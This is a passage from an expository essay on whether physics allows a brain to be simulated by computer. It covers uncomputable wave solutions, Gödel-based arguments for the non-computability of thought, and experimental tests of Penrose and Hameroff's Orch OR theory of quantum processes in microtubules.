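∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z²

where u is the size of the disturbance, such as the extra air pressure at a point, and the units make the wave's speed 1. Pour-El and Richards described a starting wave that a program can compute to any accuracy, and proved that no program can compute the wave that it turns into.

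Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*, work through the simple case of a wave that starts at rest and whose starting height q(r) depends only on the distance r from a central point. At time t, the parts of the wave that started at distance t reach the centre from all sides. The height there is the rate of change of t × q(t), which is q(t) + t q′(t), where q′ is the slope of q. If q(r) = r², for example, the height at the centre is t² + 2t² = 3t².

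The slope causes the trouble, because a program can sometimes compute a curve's height everywhere but not its slope at a particular point. A simplified recipe for such a curve starts with a flat line and runs every program. Whenever program n stops after T steps, the recipe adds a ripple only 1/2ⁿ⁺ᵀ high that crosses r = 1 with a slope of 1/2ⁿ.

The heights are computable. Running the first T programs for T steps each gives them to within 1/2ᵀ, because the ripples this leaves out add up to no more than that. The slope at r = 1 is the sum of 1/2ⁿ over all the programs that ever stop, so its nth binary digit is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it does not. If programs 1 and 3 stop and program 2 runs for ever, the slope begins 0.101. A program that could compute this slope could predict the lamp, so no such program exists. The height of the wave at the centre at time 1 is q(1) + q′(1), and no program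 can compute that either.

In 1997, Pour-El and Ning Zhong went further. According to *On Measurement and Computation* (2011), they showed that a computable starting wave can have later heights that are uncomputable around every point of a chosen region.

No real wave could have ripples this fine. A ripple with slope 1/2ⁿ and height 1/2ⁿ⁺ᵀ has a wavelength of about 6/2ᵀ. If the unit of length is a metre, a program that stops after 36 steps produces a ripple about as long as an atom is wide. Air and water consist of molecules, so they cannot carry pressure waves shorter than that. A real wave could therefore record only the programs that stop within about 36 steps, and a computer can identify those by running each program for that many steps.

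The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, whom Copeland and Shagrir quote, similarly thought that such a complicated starting wave was unlikely to arise naturally, and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal places. But he granted that the example is important because it shows that a physical process can start in a computable state and end in one that isn't computable.

### How to measure an error

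Whether the wave equation is computable also depends on how we measure the error in an approximation. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a wave, including the difference between a wave and its approximation. One norm uses the greatest height. By that norm, leaving out a ripple 1/2ⁿ⁺ᵀ high is a tiny error at the start, but it later changes the height at the centre by about 1/2ⁿ, which is 2ᵀ times as much. T has no upper limit, so the error can grow by any factor.

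Another norm uses the wave's energy, which depends on slopes and speeds. A steep ripple then counts as a large error from the start, even if it is low. The wave conserves energy, so an error stays the same size as the wave travels.

Pour-El and Richards found a general theorem that explains the difference. As *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* states it, a linear process that meets some technical conditions turns every computable state into a computable state if and only if it is bounded, which means that it never magnifies errors by more than a fixed factor. Wave motion is unbounded in the greatest-height norm but bounded in the energy norm, so in the energy norm a program that can compute the starting wave can also compute the later one. The program may still get the height wrong at an exact point, but microphones can't measure the pressure at a single point.

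Weihrauch and Zhong (1999) reached a similar conclusion in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*. A program can compute the wave's later heights if it receives the starting wave's slopes as well as its heights. For the wave in the counterexample, no program can compute those slopes. *Computing Solution Operators of Boundary-value Problems for Some Linear Hyperbolic Systems* (2013) proves that solutions are also computable when the first and second derivatives of the starting data stay below a fixed bound, which limits how sharply the starting wave can bend. Pour-El and Richards's ripples bend more and more sharply as T grows, so no such bound holds for them.

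In the forum post *non-computable waves*, Weihrauch (2000) considered whether anyone could use the effect to build a "wave computer" that outdoes a Turing machine. An experimenter could not prepare the starting wave exactly, because that would take infinitely many measurements. Closer and closer approximations to its heights would not help, because the later waves might not converge. If the approximations matched the slopes too, the later waves would converge to the right answer, but the experimenter would have to know the uncomputable slopes beforehand. Weihrauch concluded that such a machine was very unlikely.

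Boche and Pohl, who take the problem more seriously, prove that no program can always tell from the starting wave whether the later height at the centre is computable. They warn engineers who build "digital twins" of physical systems that a trustworthy simulation is not always possible. But in the same proof, smoothing the starting curve by any fixed amount, however small, makes the uncomputable slope computable. Every instrument and every warm material does some smoothing, so the warning applies much more to idealised waves than to anything in a brain.

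An equation can also fail by ceasing to have a solution. The Navier-Stokes equations treat liquids such as blood as perfectly continuous. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI proved in September 2026 that solutions can break down after a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a proof, made with extensive help from AI, for a fluid with no outside force. He did not release its numerical part, and nobody has independently checked the proof, so that case is not yet settled. In such a breakdown, the fluid's speed grows without limit and the equations predict nothing afterwards. Real blood would stop following the equations before then, because they become inaccurate when the flow varies over distances as small as a molecule. A programmer who ran into a breakdown would have to simulate the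 molecules instead.

### Versions of the physical thesis

The original Church-Turing thesis is about what a clerk can calculate by rote, so an uncomputable wave would not refute it. Such a wave might refute the physical version, depending on how that version is stated. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguishes a modest thesis, which covers only physical systems that compute, from a bold one, which covers every physical system. He does not think planets compute as they orbit, so an uncomputable orbit would refute the bold thesis but not the modest one. The claim that a computer can simulate a brain follows from the bold thesis whether or not brains compute.

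Deutsch proposed a bold version in 1985: a universal computing machine that works by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that finite means could produce. Classical physics breaks this principle because a classical particle can be in any of a continuous range of positions, more than a Turing machine has states, so the machine cannot simulate it perfectly. Deutsch therefore replaced the Turing machine with a universal quantum computer, whose states also form a continuous range, and argued that quantum physics is compatible with the principle. This change affects speed but not what is computable.

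Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's student, proved a narrower claim in 1980. He considered deterministic machines that work in separate steps, and set four conditions:

- Each state has a finite description in terms of parts, which may have parts of their own.
- The number of levels of parts within parts has a fixed limit.
- Pieces of limited size are enough to determine how the whole fits together.
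- What happens to a piece in the next step depends only on its neighbourhood.

Gandy proved that a machine meeting certain conditions can compute only what a Turing machine can. In physical terms, the conditions are that its parts cannot be arbitrarily small and its signals cannot travel arbitrarily fast. The Game of Life meets all the conditions, but a brain does not obviously meet them, because ions move smoothly and at random. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence for a limit on digital machines than for the claim that brains are computable.

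### Predicting a brain and simulating one

Simulating a brain is a different task from predicting exactly what it will do, just as producing a year of realistic Viennese weather is different from forecasting whether it will rain in Vienna on 3 May next year. A simulation of a particular woman would have to produce something she might well say at noon tomorrow, but it wouldn't have to match what she actually says. Step 4 requires only simulation, because an emulation has to reproduce behaviour only approximately. Several features of physics rule out predicting a brain's behaviour but not simulating it, though they seem to rule out both.

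A real-valued quantity such as a nerve's voltage might need infinitely many digits to write down. Most such numbers are uncomputable, meaning that no program can produce all their digits, because there are more of these numbers than there are programs. Piccinini argued on this basis that most physical processes turn one uncomputable number into another, which no Turing machine can do. Copeland and Shagrir reply that a simulation needs only approximate numbers. To find x + y to within 0.001, a computer needs x and y only to within 0.0005 each, even if both are uncomputable.

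In a brain, most of those digits keep changing. Heat makes the voltage across a square micrometre of nerve membrane fluctuate by about 0.65 millivolts, so its hundredth decimal place is never stable. A programmer can leave that digit out and still simulate a typical course of events. The omission could spoil a prediction about one particular brain, but only if something magnified the error.

Chaos can make a system unpredictable in practice even when its motion is computable. Copeland and Shagrir describe an imaginary particle that bounces between mirrors in a box so that any error in its position doubles every round. Predicting its position to within half the width of the box after 100 rounds would require knowing its starting position to within 1/2¹⁰¹, or about 4 × 10⁻³¹, of the width. If the box were a metre wide, that distance would be far smaller than a proton. The motion is still computable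 because each extra round requires only one more binary digit of the starting position, but a forecaster could not measure the position that precisely.

If brains are chaotic, nobody will be able to predict one for long, and a simulation would drift away from the brain it copied. But the real brain would also have behaved differently if a few water molecules had bumped into its neurons differently. An ordinary computer's rounding errors, about one part in 10¹⁶, are much smaller than the effects of heat. A consistent error, such as making sodium channels open slightly too easily, is a more serious problem because it could make the simulated person behave in ways that the real one never would.

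Because of quantum randomness, even perfect measurements wouldn't let us predict the future with certainty. Church proved in 1940 that no program can produce an infinite, genuinely random sequence, and Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the bold thesis is false if the universe allows both genuine randomness and infinite memory. But a person's life contains only finitely many random events, and for any finite list of events there is a program that prints it. Nobody knows beforehand which list it will be, so a program can't predict a particular life. To simulate a typical life, a program needs only a source of randomness, such as Turing's roulette wheel.

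Some questions about physical systems have no general method of solution because they concern infinitely many cases. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved this for the spectral gap, the smallest amount of energy that can lift a material out of its lowest energy state. Some materials have a gap, while others can absorb arbitrarily small amounts of energy. They designed a family of imaginary materials, flat grids of atoms whose interactions imitate a Turing machine. Whether a material has a gap depends on whether the Turing machine stops, so no program can answer the question for the whole family.

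A computer can still calculate the energies of any one finite grid. In *Computability in Quantum Mechanics*, the philosopher Wayne Myrvold distinguishes predictions that an experimenter can test in a bounded region of space and time from predictions about what a system will ever do. Suppose a woman with endless paper and an endless life carried out a Turing machine's program by hand. No general method could determine, for every program, whether she would ever finish, but a computer could simulate any given hour of her work. So undecidability does not limit the prediction or simulation of a brain with a finite lifespan.

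A hypercomputer is a machine that could compute what no Turing machine can. Pitowsky and the mathematician István Németi each proposed one that uses relativity, in which time can pass at different rates in different places. A computer with unlimited time runs a program and sends a signal if the program stops. An observer elsewhere, perhaps falling into a huge rotating black hole, has a clock on which the computer's endless future takes only an hour. If no signal arrives within that hour, the observer knows that the program never stops.

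Copeland and Shagrir report several difficulties, including that the signal might arrive with enough energy to destroy the observer and that the computer would need unlimited memory. Such a machine, if someone could build it, would also differ from a brain, where gravity has very little effect on time. Over 80 years, gravity makes the bottom of a head age about 40 billionths of a second less than the top. Step 3 covers only known physics for everyday conditions, where gravity is weak, so a black-hole computer would refute the general physical thesis without affecting either the prediction or the simulation of a brain.

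### Putting the Standard Model on a grid

A theory needs an exact definition before anyone can prove that its predictions are computable, and the Standard Model has lacked one. Physicists usually calculate with it by treating the forces as small corrections to particles that move freely. Where that fails, as it does for the mass of the proton, they replace space and time with a grid of points. They use a computer to calculate the answer for several grid spacings, then estimate what it would be if the spacing shrank to zero.

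The grid method has trouble with matter particles such as electrons, which belong to a class called fermions. A fermion can be left-handed or right-handed, depending on how its spin relates to its motion, and the weak nuclear force acts differently on the two. Physicists call a theory with this asymmetry chiral.

The equation for a fermion contains a slope, which on a grid with spacing a becomes (f(x + a) − f(x − a))/2a. If f alternates between +1 and −1 from one point to the next, the points on either side of x have equal values, so the formula gives a slope of zero, as it would for a flat line. The equation therefore gives the same result for this very rapid wave as for a slow one, and the rapid wave acts as another particle. In four dimensions, one fermion becomes sixteen, eight of them left-handed and eight right-handed. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that every grid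 version meeting a few natural conditions produces both kinds in equal numbers.

The physicist David Tong argued in *Scientific American* in 2012 that nobody knew how to simulate the Standard Model on a computer, and suggested that nature might be continuous at the most fundamental level. The physicist David Kaplan had found a partial solution in 1992. He added a fifth dimension to the grid, so that left-handed particles are on one wall and right-handed particles are on the opposite wall. This works well for the strong force, which acts on both kinds equally. More recently, he has proposed using a shape with a single boundary, which would hold only one kind.

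Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger's "overlap" method can also keep only the left-handed particles. It leaves open the phase of a complex number, an angle that someone has to choose consistently for every possible arrangement of the force fields. For more than 25 years, nobody knew how to do that for the whole Standard Model. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes a candidate solution from October 2026. Craig had a strategy but could not prove that it worked in every case, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed proof.

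In the same month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results on the theory of the strong force. One was a proof that pure quantum Yang-Mills theory, which contains the carriers of the force but no matter, exists in four dimensions. Proving this means constructing the theory exactly and showing that the construction satisfies a precise set of axioms. According to *Yang-Mills Exists*, on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), physicists had managed without such a proof by relying on thoroughly tested approximations and simulations.

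In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe how they checked the proof. A computer had already verified its logic, so they concentrated on whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. The formal statement was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang-Mills theory. The proof passed the stronger tests they devised, but they found that it did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on.

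A mathematical quantity can exist without being computable. The slope in the wave example is the sum of a series that converges, but no program can compute how close any partial sum is to the total. To compute a field theory from a grid, physicists need a bound on the error at each spacing as well as a proof that the answers converge. However, the long failure to put chiral particles on a grid was never evidence that nature does something uncomputable. Aaronson made the same point when he distinguished the limits of present methods from the limits of Turing machines.

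### The physics that a brain needs

Simulating brain chemistry does not require solving these problems. The strong force holds nuclei together, but exciting a carbon nucleus takes about 4.4 million electronvolts, over a million times as much as breaking a carbon bond, so a chemist can treat the nucleus as a point with a fixed mass and charge. The weak force reaches only about a thousandth of the width of a proton. Its most noticeable effect in the brain is the radioactive decay of perhaps 150 nuclei a second, mainly potassium. A simulation could include these decays as random events at the measured rate.

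That leaves electrons, nuclei and electromagnetism. Their energy is

H = Σ pᵢ²/2mᵢ + Σ qᵢqⱼ/(4πε₀rᵢⱼ)

The first sum is the energy of motion, where pᵢ is the momentum of particle i and mᵢ is its mass. The second sum is the electrical energy of every pair of particles, where qᵢ and qⱼ are their charges, rᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and ε₀ is a measured constant. Schrödinger's equation uses H to determine how the quantum state changes. Relativity adds small corrections, about 0.2 per cent for the innermost electrons of carbon. A model of an eye would also need to include light.

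The electrical energy becomes infinite when two charges meet, which might have made the equation break down. *Struggles With The Continuum* explains that H must be "self-adjoint", a condition that guarantees a unique state at every later time. The mathematician Tosio Kato proved in 1951 that H meets this condition.

Baez (1983), in *Recursivity in Quantum Mechanics*, proved that for any finite number of charged quantum particles, a computable starting state leads to computable later states. This is the most important result for step 3. It is unsurprising given Pour-El and Richards's theorem, because the process is bounded. The probabilities in a quantum state always add up to 1, and for the same reason the difference between two states never grows. Pratt (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relatesto Physics*, is right that the uncomputable wave example does not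 carry over to the equation that governs atoms. But the paper goes slightly too far in inferring that the example depends on physics being classical, since classical waves are also computable in the energy norm.

Baez's theorem doesn't cover all of known physics, and it assumes that somebody can supply the starting state. But it covers nearly everything that happens in a neuron, and the corrections it leaves out are small. Step 3 is therefore well supported for brains, though nobody has proved it for the whole Core Theory.

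### The cost of an exact simulation

Baez's result puts no limit on how long the computation would take. The simplest quantum particle has two levels, such as an electron's spin, which can point up or down. Its state consists of two complex numbers, one for each possibility, and the squared size of each number gives a probability. Two particles need four numbers, for up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down. Each extra particle doubles the list, so n particles need 2ⁿ numbers. At 16 bytes per number, the memory required is:

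| Particles | Numbers in the state | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 18 million gigabytes |
| 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 3 × 10⁹¹ bytes |

A cheap watch could store the quantum state of ten particles. The state of fifty would fill 18,000 one-terabyte hard drives, and describing the state of 300 would take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A program can save memory by adding up the contributions of possible histories one at a time, but the number of histories grows exponentially. A brain has 10²⁷ particles, far too many for either method.

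A quantum computer doesn't need the list because its own parts are quantum particles. In principle, 300 of its two-level units, called qubits, can hold the state of 300 two-level particles. Simulating systems of many quantum particles was one of the main reasons for proposing quantum computers (Fang, 2026, *Mathematical Analysis of Many-Body Quantum Simulation with Coulomb Potentials*). Simulating real electrons and nuclei takes more qubits because they can be in many positions. Their electrical energy also has no upper limit, which makes it harder to guarantee that the result is accurate.

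Measuring 300 qubits yields only 300 ups and downs and destroys most of the information in the 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers that describe their state. This loss does not matter for simulating a typical brain, because the task requires only one outcome drawn with the right probability. But a particle-by-particle simulation would still need at least as many qubits as the brain has particles. A quantum computer would therefore need an enormous number of qubits, though it would avoid the impossible number of values that an ordinary computer would have to store.

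Coarser models save much more. The list is so long only because particles can be entangled, which means that listing the state of each part doesn't fully describe the whole. Without entanglement, 300 two-level particles would need only 600 numbers. Chemists therefore ignore most of the entanglement and approximate the effects of the rest. A water molecule has ten electrons with three coordinates each, so a grid with ten points per coordinate would need 10³⁰ numbers for the full state of the electrons, even without their spins. Density functional theory, the method that chemists use most, works with the average density of electrons at each point, which takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid, but it relies on an approximate formula for how the electrons affect one another.

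Hodgkin and Huxley's equations are coarser still. They describe a patch of nerve membrane with four numbers, V, m, h and n, so 300 patches need 1,200. Biologists must determine how much detail a model of a whole brain needs, but a model can use so few numbers only if entanglement among the atoms in a neuron has no lasting effect on when the neuron fires.

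## Quantum processes in neurons and the claim that thought is not computable

Equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's do not include entanglement in their description of the neuron. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff think that a brain model built on such equations would not capture the mind. They propose that protein structures inside neurons perform quantum computations, that each computation ends in an event no computer can simulate, and that these events make understanding and consciousness possible.

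The proposal combines three claims that need separate evidence: quantum effects occur in living cells, they matter for thinking, and some of them are uncomputable. The first is certainly true. Quantum mechanics explains every chemical bond, and a single photon can trigger a cell in the retina. It is harder to establish whether superposition and entanglement affect thinking, but even if they do, an ordinary computer could in principle simulate the brain. Step 4 is false only if some process in the brain is uncomputable, meaning that no program can reproduce even its typical behaviour.

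### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's case for an uncomputable process comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a machine can derive theorems. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then F cannot prove G, so G is true.

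The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961). Suppose someone builds a machine and claims that it matches Lucas's mathematical ability. Lucas would answer as follows:

1. Everything the machine can prove is a theorem of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove G.
3. Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
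4. So Lucas can do something that the machine cannot.

The builder could add G to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence of its own.

Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a version about computer programs in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that a program A makes no mistakes and contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Given two numbers, q and n, A stops if it establishes that program q never stops on input n, and otherwise keeps running.

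If A is given the same number twice, it is a computation on a single number, so it appears in the list of all programs, say as program k. When the number is k itself, A tests whether program k stops on input k, which is the computation A is carrying out. If A stopped, it would have shown that this computation never stops, which would be false. So A never stops. Anyone who follows this reasoning knows that program k runs for ever on input k, but A cannot show it. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound.

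The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the standard reply in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To know that G itself is true, which the machine cannot prove, Lucas must know that F is consistent. But if F described Lucas's own reasoning, it would be an enormous program that he had no way to check for contradictions. In 1951 Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas did, that either no machine can equal the human mind or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve.

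Mathematicians have also been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege thought that the axioms of his system were truths of logic, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that he is concerned with what they can in principle establish beyond doubt. He adds that people who believed that F described their own reasoning would have to believe that F was sound. Chalmers replied in 1995 that assuming we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not we are machines. That assumption is therefore the natural one to give up, and Penrose's argument depends on it.

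People have blind spots of the same kind. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. This is not evidence that everyone else has a power Lucas lacks.

### Collapse by gravity

Penrose needed a physical process that could be uncomputable, and he looked for it in quantum measurement. A particle can be in a superposition of two places, but an experimenter who measures its position finds it in only one. Schrödinger's equation describes the superposition but not the jump to one place, which physicists call collapse. Physicists disagree about whether collapse really happens. Carroll points out that several theories explain measurement without giving minds a special role, so the puzzle of measurement is not in itself evidence against a physical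 account of the mind.

Penrose thinks that gravity causes collapse. A mass curves the space and time around it, so a mass in two places at once would produce two different curvatures at once. He argues that this situation is unstable and lasts for a time of about

τ = ħ/E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, write the energy E as

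E = (G/2) ∫∫ δρ(r) δρ(r′)/|r − r′| d³r d³r′

Here G is Newton's constant and δρ is the difference between the two densities of matter at each point. The more mass is in two places, the larger E is and the sooner the collapse comes. The physicist Lajos Diósi had proposed a similar formula earlier. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021) calculate a collapse time of 2 to 13 thousandths of a second for a mirror of 10⁻¹² kilograms in an experiment that Penrose helped to design. Nobody has yet kept so large an object in a superposition for that long.

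Hameroff suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow tubes about 24 nanometres wide that give cells their shape and carry supplies along neurons. They are made of tubulin, a protein that can switch between shapes. In the 1990s, Penrose and Hameroff developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. According to the theory, many tubulins enter a superposition of two shapes and compute together until gravity collapses the superposition. The collapse, in this theory, is a moment of experience, and its outcome influences what the neuron does next.

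In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński give a collapse time of half a second for a billion tubulins spread over about a thousand neurons. E is proportional to the number of tubulins, and the collapse time is inversely proportional to E, so a single tubulin would take about 16 years. Twenty billion would take 25 thousandths of a second, which is the length of one cycle of a 40-cycle-per-second brain rhythm that researchers have linked to consciousness.

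*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that Hameroff and Penrose changed their preferred timing for collapses in 2014. Collapses could come every ten-millionth of a second, and slower rhythms could arise from interference between them. The superposition would not have to last nearly as long, but it would have to include about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one in every ten thousand in the brain.

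### How long a superposition lasts in a brain

A superposition shows quantum effects only while its surroundings carry no record of which alternative is real. Any particle that bounces off it can carry away such a record. Physicists call this loss of quantum behaviour decoherence, and it should be very fast in a warm, wet brain.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how fast a neuron would lose a quantum superposition. When a nerve fibre 10 centimetres long fires, about a million sodium ions enter it. In a superposition of firing and not firing, each ion would be on both sides of the membrane, about 10 nanometres apart. A water molecule that hits an ion moves off differently depending on where the ion was, and this destroys the superposition. A superposition of a single ion would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and with a million ions the first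 such collision would come about a million times sooner.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered an electrical kink that travels along the tube and might be in two places at once. The nearest ion outside the tube feels a different force in each case, which destroys the superposition after a time of about

τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT)/(Nq²s)

where a is the distance to the ion, m is its mass, kT is the energy of heat motion, N is the number of charges in the kink, q is the charge of an electron and s is the distance between the two positions. The result is about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

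Hagan and colleagues replied that nobody had proposed a kink in superposition. In Orch OR, the atomic nuclei of a tubulin are displaced by only about their own width, so s is about ten million times smaller than Tegmark assumed. They also replaced the kink's charge with tubulin's weaker electrical imbalance and accounted for water weakening electric forces. These changes raised the estimate to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They raised it further by supposing that a gel and layers of ordered water shield bundles of microtubules.

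| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Neuron both firing and not firing (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Kink in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Tubulin in two shapes (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same with shielding (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| A nerve impulse, for comparison | 10⁻³ |
| Collapse of a billion tubulins in Orch OR | 0.5 |

The correction to s is fair, because Tegmark tested a different model. But Hagan and colleagues used the electrical imbalance of a single tubulin, while Orch OR requires a billion or more tubulins in one superposition. Each tubulin has its own neighbouring ions, and any of them can destroy the superposition. If they do so independently, the formula's assumptions imply that the decoherence time is divided by the square root of the number of tubulins. For a billion tubulins, 10⁻⁴ seconds becomes about three billionths of a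 second, and even the highest shielded figure becomes about three millionths, both far shorter than half a second.

Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula implies that superpositions last longer in warmer surroundings, which is the opposite of what physicists observe. *Quantum Models of Mind* argues that they were wrong about the range of temperatures to which the formula applies.

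Both sides agree that a neuron doesn't stay in a superposition of firing and not firing long enough to matter. This supports models that describe nerve impulses with a few ordinary numbers. Tegmark adds that a well-shielded quantum process elsewhere in the brain would lose its coherence as soon as it communicated with neurons. Hagan and colleagues reply that in Orch OR the gel melts after each computation and lets the result out. The computation would still have to stay coherent until then.

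### The underground test

An experiment beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy tested gravity-related collapse without putting anything large into a superposition. Penrose's formula gives only the time a collapse takes, but Diósi had supplied equations for the process, in which collapse gives every particle slight random pushes. Charged particles radiate when pushed, so by these equations all ordinary matter should emit faint X-rays and gamma rays.

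The strength of the glow depends on R₀, the distance over which each particle's mass is spread out. If the mass were at a single point, E would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly. Penrose suggested setting R₀ to the particle's quantum spread, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres for a nucleus in the detector's cold germanium.

Donadi and colleagues surrounded a germanium crystal with copper and lead and recorded radiation for about 62 days. They expected 506 events from ordinary radioactivity and counted 576. Collapse should have added 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹/R₀³ events, with R₀ in metres. For Penrose's value of R₀, that is about 144,000 events, so they ruled that value out. If Diósi's equations hold, R₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres. Curceanu and colleagues report that XENONnT, a dark matter detector, has since raised this lower limit to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

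Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and other members of the Gran Sasso team, stress that this result excludes only the combination of Diósi's equations with Penrose's value for R₀. R₀ could still be larger, or the random pushes could be too slow to produce much high-energy radiation. Penrose's formula for the collapse time remains untested because it predicts no radiation by itself. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) proposes a version in which collapse is deterministic and produces no radiation.

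The limit still counts against Orch OR if Diósi's equations are right. The half-second figure assumes that each nucleus is a compact ball a few million-billionths of a metre wide. If its mass were spread over a region about 100,000 times wider, moving it by the width of the ball would hardly change where the mass was. E would then be so small that collapse would take more than a trillion times longer. Defenders of Orch OR therefore need different equations for collapse, and Penrose has not provided any.

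### Ultraviolet light and anaesthetics

Other experiments have looked for quantum effects in microtubules. When many molecules share a single packet of light energy, they can release it together faster than one molecule could alone, which physicists call superradiance. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, predicted this for tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light. Faster emission leaves less time for energy to escape as heat, so superradiance should increase the fraction of absorbed light that a microtubule re-emits.

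In Babcock and colleagues' 2023 preprint, that share was 12.4 per cent for free tryptophan, 10.6 per cent for tubulin and 17.6 per cent for whole microtubules. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* gives 6.8 per cent for tubulin and 12.7 to 21.3 per cent for microtubules. The increase from tubulin to microtubules fits the model's prediction, but the model also predicted a slight increase from free tryptophan to tubulin, where the measurements show a decrease. The team measured purified proteins in solution and only calculated the effect for the larger bundles found in neurons.

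The quantum states involved are short-lived. Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026), in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, simulated the eight tryptophans in one unit of tubulin. In the state that emits light fastest, coherence mostly disappeared within about a nanosecond. In the state that emits slowest, it lasted throughout the 80 nanoseconds they plotted, less than a ten-thousandth of the duration of a nerve impulse. They do not assume that neurons compute with ultraviolet light. An excited tryptophan moves hardly any mass, so superradiance doesn't test Penrose's idea about gravity.

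Anaesthetics do have some effect on these states. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an experiment in which light energy travelled 6.6 nanometres along microtubules, but only 5.6 to 5.8 nanometres with an anaesthetic present. The experimenters suggested that the drugs change how the protein screens electric forces. Even without a drug, the energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin unit, which is about 8 nanometres.

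In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether microtubules are involved in losing consciousness. They gave eight male rats a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules, exposed them to the anaesthetic gas isoflurane, and timed how long it took before a rat placed on its back failed to right itself within 30 seconds. The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer after the drug than before it (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds). The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

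The order of the sessions weakens this result. Every rat had its drug-free sessions first, so the delay might have occurred because the rats grew used to the gas. Khan and colleagues made a deliberately high estimate that this tolerance could explain 40 seconds of the delay, and concluded that the drug must explain the rest. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the whole delay was only 13 to 43 seconds. In four other rats that never received the drug, the time to lose consciousness also rose by 69 seconds between early and late sessions, although this took about 70 days.

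Ma and Wang report that a 2025 study of mice, using different microtubule drugs, broadly replicated the effect. In *Conscious active inference II*, the head of the laboratory behind the rat study calls the mouse result a dramatic confirmation. If the effect is real, microtubules probably play some part in anaesthesia, but not necessarily a quantum one. Microtubules carry supplies to the places where neurons signal to each other, and Khan and colleagues accept that an anaesthetic might disrupt that transport.

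Other researchers look outside microtubules for quantum effects on thinking. The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed that the spins of phosphorus nuclei become entangled inside small clusters of calcium phosphate and later make separate neurons release their signals together. Ma and Wang describe a test in mice in which calcium with nuclear spin and calcium without it had the same effect on anaesthesia, which counts against the proposal. Forms of xenon with nuclear spin were weaker anaesthetics in mice than forms without it, which gives some support to a role for spin, but ordinary quantum chemistry could also explain the difference. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* mentions plans to repeat the xenon comparison in fruit flies and lab-grown brain tissue, but there are no results yet.

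### From quantum to uncomputable

Even if future experiments show that microtubules perform quantum computation, that will not make the brain uncomputable. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that even if quantum computation were required, digital systems might not be ruled out, depending on whether quantum computation counts as digital. Hagan and colleagues suggest that quantum computation might provide the non-computational element that Penrose believes in, but it can't do so by itself, because the uncomputable part would have to be the collapse of the quantum state.

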